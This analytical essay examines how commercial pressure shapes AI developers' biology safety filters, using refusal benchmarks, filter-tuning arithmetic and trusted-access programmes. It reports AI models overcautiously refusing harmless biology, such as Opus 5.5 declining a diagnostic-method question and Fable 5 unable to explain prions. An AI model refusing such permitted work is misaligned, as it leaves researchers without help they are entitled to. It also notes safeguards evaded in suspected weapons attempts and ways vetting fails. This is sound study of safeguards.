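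Quick's question was about finding infections by sequencing the DNA in a patient's sample. Most of that DNA is human, so laboratories can add saponin, a soap-like substance that bursts human cells, and an enzyme that destroys the DNA they release. He asked how saponin acts on the cells and why the method works best in very salty water. Little has been published on the mechanism. Each model searched the literature and wrote a report, which Quick graded:

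| Model | Effort setting | Grade | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | max | 85% | $0.99 | 27 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | max | 85% | $0.05 | 3 min |
| GLM-5.3 | max | 75% | $0.36 | 5 min |
| Claude Opus 5 | high | 75% | $2.15 | 7 min |
| Kimi K3 | high | 75% | $0.61 | 19 min |
| GLM-5.3 | high | 70% | $0.30 | 9 min |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | high | 70% | $0.07 | 14 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 60% | $0.04 | 4 min |
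| Claude Opus 5.5 | high | refused | $0.02 | – |

The test is weak evidence that the open models are better than Claude, because both grades of 85% went to open models on their highest effort setting, which the two biologists didn't try with Claude. On the setting they did use for Claude, no open model beat Opus 5. They also ran each combination of model and setting only once, so some of DeepSeek's rise from 60% to 85% between settings may be luck. The same person wrote the question and graded the answers, and the post doesn't mention hiding the models' names from the grader. With one question and one grader, differences of 10 or 15 points mean almost nothing, and the result might be quite different for a question about protein design.

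The comparison shows that a biologist whom Opus 5.5 refused could get a good answer to this question elsewhere for five cents, without being vetted. The question concerned a method for diagnosing infections, so the refusal lost Anthropic some goodwill and probably prevented no harm.

### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. If they were years behind, most blocked researchers would put up with the filters. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

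How far open-weight models lag depends on the subject. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag was six to seven months for cybersecurity in October and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. A figure for biology would be more useful here, and could be higher or lower than the average. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich.

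An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable, because closed models can improve a lot in that time. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimated that the open model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, because GPT-5.4 had reached the same score of 51 that much earlier. But Fable 5, which had just come out, scored 60.

Fable's score hardly matters to a blocked researcher, though, because Fable won't answer. The researcher has to choose between an open-weight model and Opus 5, the fallback for Fable 5. Quick gave Opus 5 about the same grades as the open models. If that holds for other questions, a biologist who switches to an open model loses very little on the questions that Fable blocks, but quite a lot on everything else.

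The sensible response is then to keep the subscription and send only the blocked questions elsewhere. Some laboratories, including the American doctoral student's, already use several models. A developer that over-blocks may therefore lose only part of a biologist's spending. This is another reason to think that the worst case in the earlier revenue estimate is too high, since it assumes that all the biologists and chemists leave. If open models fell further behind, biologists would lose more on each blocked question but would have less reason to leave.

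Attackers can switch to open-weight models too. Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 each refused only one of 75 attempts to get help with the openly harmful prompts in RefusalBench. A filter on a closed model can therefore deny attackers only the capabilities that open models don't yet have. If open models trail closed ones in biology by close to the average lag, the filter protects each new capability for about four months. That delay is still useful, especially if defenders use the time, but the protection is more temporary than researchers might expect given how much the filters inconvenience them.

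### Customers who object to stored data

The clearest evidence that safety rules can lose a developer customers concerns data retention, not refusals. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days to look for misuse. A bank or hospital with strict rules about confidential data may be unable to accept this even if the model never refuses anything.

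Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that business customers disliked Anthropic's data retention rule, and that Anthropic named it as a risk to its success, particularly if competitors promised to store nothing. OpenAI made that promise in August. Anthropic talked to more than 100 business customers and learned that many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model that stores their data. It dropped the requirement in September, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. In November it began introducing a replacement, in which customers keep the data on their own servers for 30 days and an automated system checks it for signs of cyberattacks. Anthropic gets an alert if the system finds something, but says it cannot see the data.

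Some customers probably did go elsewhere in the meantime, but it is hard to say how many. Zvi points to the discussion of retention on page 49 of Anthropic's prospectus and lists these departures among the reasons the company's revenue grew by "only" 45% in the third quarter. He also mentions that people disliked several of the Opus models and that GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Nobody outside Anthropic can separate these causes or tell from them how many biologists left because of a filter.

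Drug companies have reason to object to both rules. A filter interrupts their work on toxins and viruses, and retention leaves a record of their unpatented molecules with a possible competitor. If they complain to Anthropic about safety rules, they may well be more worried about the stored data than about the filter.

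## How a developer decides how strict to be

A developer could end the complaints about its filter by switching it off. It keeps the filter because, although blocking a harmless request (a false positive) loses business, allowing a dangerous one (a false negative) risks harm.

A filter's detection rate is the share of harmful requests it blocks, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. The filter typically uses a classifier to score how suspicious each request looks, and blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Improving both rates at once requires a better classifier.

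### A million requests

Suppose users send a million biology requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the developer can choose between three filters. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Filter | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 5% | 5 | 49,995 |
| Loose | 90% | 1% | 10 | 9,999 |
| More accurate | 95% | 1% | 5 | 9,999 |

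The strict filter blocks 95 harmful requests and 49,995 harmless ones, or 526 wrongful blocks for every correct one. Harmful requests are so rare that even the more accurate filter makes about 105 wrongful blocks for every correct one. Nearly everyone who is blocked will therefore have a good reason to complain, even if the filter is well designed.

The loose filter blocks 39,996 fewer harmless requests than the strict one but misses five more harmful ones. If each wrongful block costs the developer $0.50 in lost business, switching to the loose filter saves the developer about $20,000. The switch is therefore profitable unless each additional missed request costs the developer more than about $4,000.

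The same reasoning works for a single request. The developer should block it if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

where *p* is the chance that the request is harmful, *H* is what a missed harmful request costs the developer, and *c* is what a wrongful block costs it. With *c* at $0.50 and *H* at $4,000, the dividing line is a chance of about one in 8,000. If *H* is $1 million, the line falls to one in two million. The average request in the example has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, so a developer that puts the cost this high should block nearly all of biology and allow only questions that are obviously innocent. A filter that refuses first-year questions about cancer looks absurd, but it can follow from a fairly ordinary calculation.

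Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average, compared with ten if the chance is 10%. Every failed attempt gives the developer another opportunity to notice and close the account, so counting only missed requests leaves out the strict filter's added chance of stopping an attacker before one succeeds.

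### Harm to other people

The calculation so far includes only the developer's own costs, but other people would bear most of the harm from a biological attack. Suppose each missed request has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an epidemic that costs the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 million per missed request, of which the developer might expect to bear $1,000 through lawsuits and lost reputation. It would then make $15,000 by choosing the loose filter, while the five extra misses would cost everyone else about $5 million.

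Wrongful blocks hurt other people too. If each one costs a researcher $5 worth of time, the loose filter saves researchers about $200,000, far less than the $5 million in expected harm from its extra misses, so the strict filter is still better for society. But if each missed request had only a one in 100 million chance of causing an epidemic, that expected harm would be $50,000 and the strict filter would be wasteful. Nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth. A developer that ignores harm to others will be too lax if the risk of an epidemic is high, and one that ignores researchers' time will be too strict if it is low.

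The more accurate filter avoids this dilemma, because it earns the developer the same $20,000 as the loose one without any extra misses. But somebody has to develop it. If that costs $5 million, the filter pays for itself after 250 million requests. Changing a threshold is free and takes effect at once, so a developer in a hurry will be tempted to do that instead.

A developer can use a more accurate classifier to catch more attackers while keeping the false-positive rate at 5%, or to wrongly block fewer customers while keeping the detection rate at 95%. Commercial demand favours the second option, so it can reduce the safety gained from better classifiers even when no filter gets worse at stopping attackers.

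### Why Fable 5 blocked almost all biology

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a filter that sent most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Its previous filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer relied on the narrow version because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

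One of its tests concerned adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect how the virus's outer shell assembles, using unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic hadn't trained its models for this task, but the strongest ones beat specialised protein models. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

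The worry about attackers also had some basis. In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Mondo's *Razvijali biološko oružje pomoću AI?* reports that Anthropic identified about 35 such attempts between November 2025 and September 2026, which it suspected had state backing, and that users got past the safeguards in at least five cases. The users aroused suspicion by hiding their identities and locations. Their questions alone could have come from people working on vaccines or antidotes. Anthropic can't count attackers who hid better, so these figures don't show what share of attackers it detects.

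A broad filter also let Anthropic start selling Fable 5 sooner. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the filter. The rough estimate of what science is worth to Anthropic implies that biologists and chemists provide 2.5% to 4.5% of its revenue. If they provided a similar share of Fable 5's revenue, delaying the model would have cost Anthropic more than twenty times as much as blocking every biologist and chemist for the same period.

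Commercial pressure probably made the biology filter stricter, because the developer could sell the model to programmers early only with a crude filter. The pressure could still have added risk, because once the model was released, it could help any outside attacker who got past the filter.

Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, including programmers who never ask about biology. For biologists, Fable 5 was hardly an upgrade, because it scored about the same as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's tests when its filters triggered. Silicon Canals complained that Fable 5 couldn't explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes disease) without switching to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

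Opus 5, which took over as the fallback after its release in July, beat Opus 4.8 on all of Anthropic's life-science tests, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. It scored 10.2 percentage points higher on organic chemistry and 7.7 points higher on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Wrongly blocked users lose less when the fallback is better, so the developer can keep a strict filter for longer. But blocked attackers also get better help, which is acceptable only if the fallback model is itself fairly safe.

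### What changed in August

Anthropic spent several weeks retuning the classifier. It rewrote the classifier's rules, which it calls a constitution, to describe harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. Retuning takes time partly because the classifier also has to withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a forbidden request past a safeguard.

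On 7 August Anthropic announced that the new filter had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. The filter now interrupted far fewer requests to interpret a laboratory result, discuss symptoms or teach biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic said Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. The customers with the most to gain from automated research therefore got very little from the change.

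The 85% figure is also ambiguous. In August Anthropic described it as the drop in biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as the drop in fallbacks for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the September description is right, total biology fallbacks may have fallen by less than 85%, because research questions still triggered the filter.

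The value of avoiding a block depended on the product. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that programmers who hadn't enabled the fallback in their own software got no answer when the filter triggered. A company with a medical tool built on Claude could therefore gain more from the update than someone chatting in Anthropic's app, where a block meant a somewhat weaker answer.

### Added risk or better accuracy?

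Anthropic says its August update improved accuracy and also moved the boundary to let through many requests in its safety margin. Narrowing that margin means accepting some risk, because it exists to catch dangerous requests that look harmless.

The change probably mostly made the classifier more accurate. Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which is much more work than raising the threshold, and it kept the most dangerous subjects blocked. Answers to most of the newly allowed questions would give an attacker little that isn't in a textbook.

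Whether the update added risk depends on how many more harmful requests the new filter misses, which Anthropic hasn't published. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the launch filter blocked 90% of harmless biology requests and 99% of harmful ones. Cutting the false positives by 85% would leave 13.5% of harmless requests blocked. If the new filter still blocked 99% of harmful requests, the update added no risk, but if it blocked 97%, three times as many got through. Customers would have noticed the same improvement in either case. Anthropic says only that the new filter still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

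Anthropic does publish detection rates for another of its systems, in which Claude assesses after answering whether the conversation looked harmful, and staff can investigate the ones it flags. On Fable 5, this system catches 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. These rates leave out anything that both systems miss. A false alarm takes some of the reviewers' time but doesn't interrupt a customer, so Anthropic can flag more conversations. A similar before-and-after figure for the biology filter would probably be of little use to attackers.

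Even a good detection rate applies only to the requests that reach the filter. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats with its models for 11 months. Contractors are presumably much less likely than the general public to be attackers, but the classifiers could not have caught one who was, at any threshold.

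Later changes are easier to judge, because outsiders began to measure both kinds of error. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test of 398 high-risk and 144 harmless prompts that SecureBio now repeats on released models. Between 29 October and 5 November, the share of harmless prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, or about 28 more prompts. It still refused about 99% of the high-risk prompts, so the change looks much more like a better filter than a higher threshold for refusal.

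However, the test is too small to rule out some added risk. Refusing 99% of 398 prompts means missing about four, and missing eight would have lowered the refusal rate by only one percentage point. Going from the strict to the loose filter in the worked example also doubles the misses. The number of misses is more informative than the percentage caught, because a very good filter can let through twice as many attackers with little change in that percentage.

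xAI's Grok 4.7 changed in a more worrying way. Since early October, its refusals of high-risk prompts have fallen from 88.5% to about 80%, so it now misses nearly three quarters more of them. In return, it answers slightly more of the harmless prompts, but it was already answering about 97%. Suppose that its false-positive rate fell by two percentage points. At the rates in the worked example, and with a wrongful block still costing $0.50, that bargain would pay only if a missed request cost xAI less than about $1,200. SecureBio traces the shift to the filter and not to the model, but that leaves open whether xAI intended it.

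### Stricter, then looser

The table lists changes to biology filters since May 2025, mostly at Anthropic. It isn't complete, because developers also adjust their filters after release without announcing it.

| Date | Model | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Stricter safeguards than on any earlier Anthropic model | Tighter |
| By May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Blocks harmless biology that earlier models answer | Tighter |
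| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Most biology and chemistry goes to Opus 4.8 | Tighter |
| By July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Refusals of high-risk prompts rise from 46% to 74% | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Released without Fable's biology fallbacks | Looser than Fable 5 |
| 7 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests | Looser |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Keeps the August filter | Unchanged |
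| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gets a filter like Fable's, with fallback to Opus 5 | Tighter |
| October 2026 | Grok 4.7 | Refusals of high-risk prompts fall from 88.5% to about 80% | Looser |
| By 5 November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Answers to harmless prompts rise from 37.3% to 56.7% | Looser |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | About 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 | Looser |

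New models can have stricter filters than the ones they replace, which counts against the explanation that filters mainly loosen as demand grows. Opus 5.5 is the clearest example. Its predecessor, Opus 5, had no biology fallbacks because Anthropic considered it less dangerous in that area than Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Two months later, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 a filter for virology, toxicology and molecular design, as *Anthropic запретила Opus 5.5 помогать в разработке LLM* (2026) reports. Constantinides received a notice on bede.im that Opus 5.5 is "more capable and has stronger safeguards as a result".

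That notice fits a different explanation, in which developers add limits when a model becomes much more capable and later refine them. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. In an article reproduced on Longterm Wiki, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested that people might be able to use Opus 4 to synthesise something like Covid. Opus 4.7 is a less certain example because the reason for its strictness is unclear. Users told AI Productivity that it cut off biology conversations that Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, handled without trouble.

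Anthropic has refined its filters fairly quickly, loosening Fable 5's 59 days after launch and Opus 5.5's after about six weeks. But it released five Fable and Opus models between June and November, so a biologist who always wants the newest one may spend a good part of the year under the stricter launch filters.

The second explanation depends heavily on what counts as a step in capability, which the developer decides. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can help make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 if it can help make new ones. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also judged that Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 for vetted users, had not reached CB-2.

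Mythos 5.2 had nevertheless improved. In one exercise, teams of experts wrote research reports with its help, and graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. None of the reports scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi agrees with the verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but complains that Anthropic doesn't explain how high the numbers would have to be to change its conclusion.

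Commercial pressure would be hardest to see in the decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that declares a threshold crossed has to restrict a model it wants to sell. If it always finds a reason to put off that declaration until the next model, its safeguards can end up too weak even if it refines its filters honestly. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, but an outsider who doesn't know where the threshold is can't tell whether the company has moved it.

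A comparison with cybersecurity suggests that demand plays a somewhat larger role. In September Anthropic began letting everyone use Fable 5.1 to find security flaws in software, though not to write programs that exploit them. It has made no similar exception for dual-use biology. With Fable 5.2, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Help Net Security. Programmers are Anthropic's best-known source of revenue, so wrongly blocking a cybersecurity request probably costs the company more. But failing to block a harmful request probably also does less damage in cybersecurity, since companies can repair a software flaw once they know about it. Both differences favour a looser filter, and the size of the change doesn't show which mattered more.

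None of the refinements lets the public use the models for professional work in virology, toxicology or molecular design. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research, and both it and Opus 5.5 send those questions to Opus 5. Customers without special access who pay for the best model available in November therefore often get answers in these subjects from Opus 5, which was the second-best model in July.

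Anthropic loses more from this arrangement over time, because open-weight models have probably caught up with Opus 5 in general ability by now. Unless Anthropic offers researchers something better than Opus 5, they will take their blocked questions to open models. Anthropic can make that offer to vetted researchers without changing the public filter.

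## Wider access for vetted researchers

A filter that screens only the text of a question has to treat a vaccine maker and an anonymous stranger the same way when they ask the same question about a toxin. Trusted access lets the developer relax the filter only for the vaccine maker.

### Why the same question can get two answers

In the earlier example of a filter, one in 10,000 biology requests was harmful and each wrongful block cost the developer $0.50 in lost business. If answering a harmful request costs it $1 million on average, answering a request from the public carries an expected cost of $100, so the developer should block it. Now suppose that only one in a million requests from vetted drug companies is harmful, and that each wrongful block loses $50 because these customers spend a lot and can go elsewhere. The expected cost of answering falls to $1, so the developer should answer.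 (All these numbers are invented.)

Vetting therefore separates customers both by risk and by how much they will pay, and in this example the case for giving drug companies access depends on both. If wrongly blocking a drug company lost only $0.50, the developer should still block it. If members of the public paid as much as drug companies, the expected cost of $100 would still exceed the $50 lost by blocking them. The developer knows from its invoices what a customer pays but has to guess the risk, so it may be tempted to treat a large customer as a safe one.

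Relaxing the filter also increases the harm an attacker could do. If the unfiltered answers are a hundred times as useful to an attacker, the expected cost of answering the drug company rises from $1 to $100, and the developer should block the company again. It therefore makes sense to keep the most dangerous subjects blocked even for vetted users.

### OpenAI's three programmes

OpenAI vets organisations before they can use GPT-Rosalind, the biology model it sells for half the price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says an applicant must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and run the model in a secure environment open only to approved users. Its first customers included Amgen, Moderna and the non-profit Allen Institute. In Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, OpenAI's Yunyun Wang says the aim is to maximise use while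 limiting misuse.

These criteria are sensible but vague. A large drug company probably already has a biosafety committee and a security department, while a start-up might have to hire someone before applying.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a second programme, which offers free access to GPT-Rosalind to teams that build defences against epidemics. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, develops software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up vaccine development.

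Applicants to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* describe who is involved, what they will do and where, and how they will share the results. They also answer questions about biosecurity, access controls and their team's readiness. Each answer is limited to 2,500 characters, or roughly 400 words. OpenAI doesn't give detailed feedback on rejected proposals, so a team may never learn whether the problem was its science or its security.

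OpenAI gives priority to projects that plan to share their results widely. Wide sharing is fine for an early-warning system, but vetting the model's users does not limit who can read what they publish.

The third programme gives selected institutions a less restricted version of OpenAI's services. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it is for institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and they request an application through their account representative. OpenAI considers each applicant's biosafety, security and intended work. Admitted institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons and monitors for abuse.

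### What Anthropic unlocks

Anthropic vets biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Mythos 5.1, which it released on 1 September 2026, is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Anthropic said life scientists in the programme would get safeguards designed for professional research, and that all its other safeguards would stay in place. A vetted biologist can therefore use Mythos to design drug molecules, but not to write programs that exploit security flaws.

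Microsoft advertised Mythos 5.1 as having "full cyber and bio capabilities", which is an overstatement. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by the life-sciences consultancy IntuitionLabs, cites Anthropic's technical documentation, which says that classifiers still check Mythos for the same categories of harm as Fable 5. The classifiers presumably block less on Mythos. The guide also says that Anthropic has described its vetting process only in general terms.

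For drug designers, the looser safeguards may matter more than the choice of model. The programme now covers Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports protein-design test scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2, 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards and 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Vetted users may not get Opus with every safeguard off, but it could still be nearly as useful to them as the newest Mythos.

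Vetting makes much less difference to science in general. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific work, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5.1's list price. But customers give up some privacy, because Anthropic still keeps their Mythos data for 30 days by default. Until the replacement system is available, some cybersecurity customers can keep existing agreements that Anthropic will store none of their data. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists, although drug companies have at least as much reason to want one.

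Some academics can get an exemption from the filter without paying. In July Anthropic (2026) offered free credits for research on rare diseases, and said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Anthropic says its wider credit programme requires a biosecurity assessment of each application. *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the 20 foundations, institutions and research groups that were partners in the programme by late October.

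The head of a university laboratory must verify their position with Anthropic to get free seats for the laboratory, but this verification doesn't lift any of the restrictions on biology.

### Google DeepMind's restrictions

Google DeepMind has also restricted access to its scientific systems, but not only for safety. In November 2024 it released the parameters of AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. Academics had to apply for the parameters and could use them only for non-commercial work. Meanwhile Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same owner as DeepMind, was using AlphaFold 3 in its own projects.

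In 2025 Google let research organisations apply to become "trusted testers" of its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose hypotheses. An application process like this can protect the public, protect a business or limit the number of early users, and outsiders often can't tell which purpose matters most.

### How many biologists have got in?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many biologists it has admitted or how many applicants it has rejected. The nearest figure is for Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity defenders. About 200 organisations in more than 15 countries had joined it by June 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

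A rejection rate would help only a little, because a 99% approval rate could mean either that the developer's review is lax or that dishonest people don't bother to apply. The number of approved users the developer later suspended, and the reasons for those suspensions, would be more useful.

### How vetting can fail

The most obvious failure is an unapproved person using an approved account. Suppose a developer admits 1,000 organisations with 50 users each, and criminals steal one account in 10,000 each year. They would get five accounts a year, and could use each one to get answers to many questions that the public filter blocks. Sharing is probably more common than theft, because a scientist in a hurry may lend a password to an unvetted student. OpenAI makes organisations responsible for keeping unapproved people out, so one careless organisation can defeat the safeguard.

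An approved user can be an attacker. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of person a vetting programme would admit, because he had decades of relevant experience and worked in biodefence.

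A legitimate institution may also do dangerous work. According to OpenAI, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind in a system for screening mutant enzymes, partly to develop treatments and partly to characterise emerging biological threats. This is reasonable work for a defence laboratory, but it can produce knowledge that an attacker would want.

Researchers whose government the developer doesn't trust are even harder to judge. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the life scientists Anthropic reported blocking in September had concealed their locations and the purpose of their work, and some requests came through a platform whose users included virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Anthropic couldn't determine whether the researchers meant any harm, and Business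 Standard mentions that Anthropic's claims met some scepticism. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic shared information about the cases with governments and other companies.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the researchers had been vetted, so this was not a failure of trusted access. It is a fairly good argument for checking identities, because the researchers' intentions weren't clear from their questions alone. But confirming that someone is a virologist at a research institute doesn't show what they intend either.

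Another problem is that many scientists reach a model through another company's software. Benchling, for instance, sells software to laboratories and lets scientists ask Claude about their data. If a developer relaxed its safeguards for such a platform, it would also have to trust the platform to vet its customers, because they might all appear to the developer as a single approved account.

Developers can limit the damage from all these failures by continuing to block the worst requests and by keeping logs. Logs are most useful against stolen accounts, since a sudden change in a user's questions is suspicious. They are less useful against an insider whose job is to study dangerous pathogens.

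### Responsible deployment or a premium product?

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* argues for vetting on the grounds that trusted access lets the company advance capability and safety together. A good argument for this is that the months before open-weight models catch up are much more useful if people who screen DNA orders or develop vaccines can use the model in the meantime, and a developer that blocked everyone would waste much of that time.

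On price alone, vetted access isn't a premium product, though critics can call it one because companies get the real model while the public gets a filtered version. Neither GPT-Rosalind nor Mythos 5.2 costs more than its developer has charged for its general flagship, and some researchers pay nothing. IntuitionLabs points out that an organisation can't unlock biology on Claude simply by paying more.

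The criticism is stronger about who can qualify. Service agreements, security departments and compliance staff cost money, and the cost doesn't shrink much for a small laboratory. If qualifying costs $50,000, Moderna can easily afford it, but a university group might have to give up a doctoral student. The cost falls hardest on scientists in poor countries, who already complain of unequal access.

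Vetting also creates a group of paying customers with an interest in the rules. They will probably want more subjects unlocked and less of their data stored. They may not want more organisations admitted, because a drug company with access to Mythos has an advantage over a competitor without it. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, already sits on Anthropic's board. His position could make Anthropic more receptive to drug makers' complaints, or better informed about how they handle dangerous material. There is no public sign that he has pushed for looser rules.

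On balance, vetting probably makes it easier to keep the public filter strict. Drug companies have the most money to spend of any users in biology, and once they have access, they have little reason to care how the filter affects everyone else.

But the pressure remains, because the company that reviews an application also earns money by approving it. Outsiders can test a public filter by sending it prompts, as SecureBio does, but they can't easily test an admissions process. A developer could therefore start approving doubtful organisations without changing its published rules.

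### Who could get in, and when

Eligibility widened quickly in 2026:

| Date | Programme or model | Who could get access |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | GPT-Rosalind | Qualified business customers in the United States |
| 29 May | Rosalind Biodefense | Vetted developers worldwide, and selected US and allied government partners |
| June | Mythos 5 | Selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers |
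| August | Life Sciences Verification Program | First participants |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Selected US organisations |
| 11 September | GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations; life scientists can apply |

The date for Rosalind Biodefense comes from *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026). According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic's programme for life scientists was still invitation-only in early September.

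Anthropic had already planned much of this expansion when it launched Mythos 5 in June. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported at the time that the company intended to let selected researchers use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards. The later expansion is therefore weak evidence that customers forced Anthropic to change its mind, though it may have expected their demands when it made the plan.

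Anthropic developed the life-science programme in partnership with the US government, and said in September that it was coordinating with the government to admit more domestic and foreign organisations. Anthropic therefore can't widen access entirely at its own discretion, at least for Mythos.

There is little published evidence that wider access is safe. When OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind available worldwide, its announcement gave no figures on misuse, suspended accounts or audits of customers. Anthropic published test results for Mythos 5.1, which was more capable than Mythos 5 but, in the company's judgment, still below the next risk tier. Those tests measured the model's capabilities and did not examine whether vetting keeps dangerous people from using it.

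A few months without a known incident would not be very reassuring either. Access to GPT-Rosalind expanded worldwide after just under five months. Suppose 200 organisations had used it for that long. Even if 3.6% of organisations misused the model each year, there would be about a one in 20 chance of no misuse in that time. At that rate of misuse, 1,000 organisations would produce 36 cases a year. Some misuse would also go undetected, so a clean record is even weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

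Developers could learn more by testing their vetting directly. In 2007, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office set up a fake company and obtained a real licence to buy radioactive material within about a month. OpenAI or Anthropic could pay outsiders to apply for access as invented laboratories, then publish how often the applications succeed.

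## Rivals, governments and liability

A developer loses customers over a strict filter only if those customers can get an answer somewhere else. If every developer blocked the same questions about toxins, a drug chemist would be annoyed but keep the subscription. Open-weight models are one alternative, but many companies would rather switch from Claude to GPT or Gemini. How strict a developer can be without losing customers therefore depends on how strict the other developers are.

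### A game for two developers

Suppose developers A and B each earn $100 million a year from biologists, and both have strict filters. Either can loosen its filter by accepting more risk. If only one does, it takes $40 million of business from the other. But each loosened filter also costs both developers $30 million a year in expected losses, because an attack that used one company's model would probably bring lawsuits and hasty regulation for the whole industry. (All the numbers are invented.) The results, in millions of dollars a year, are:

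| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | A 100, B 100 | A 30, B 110 |
| **A loosens** | A 110, B 30 | A 40, B 40 |

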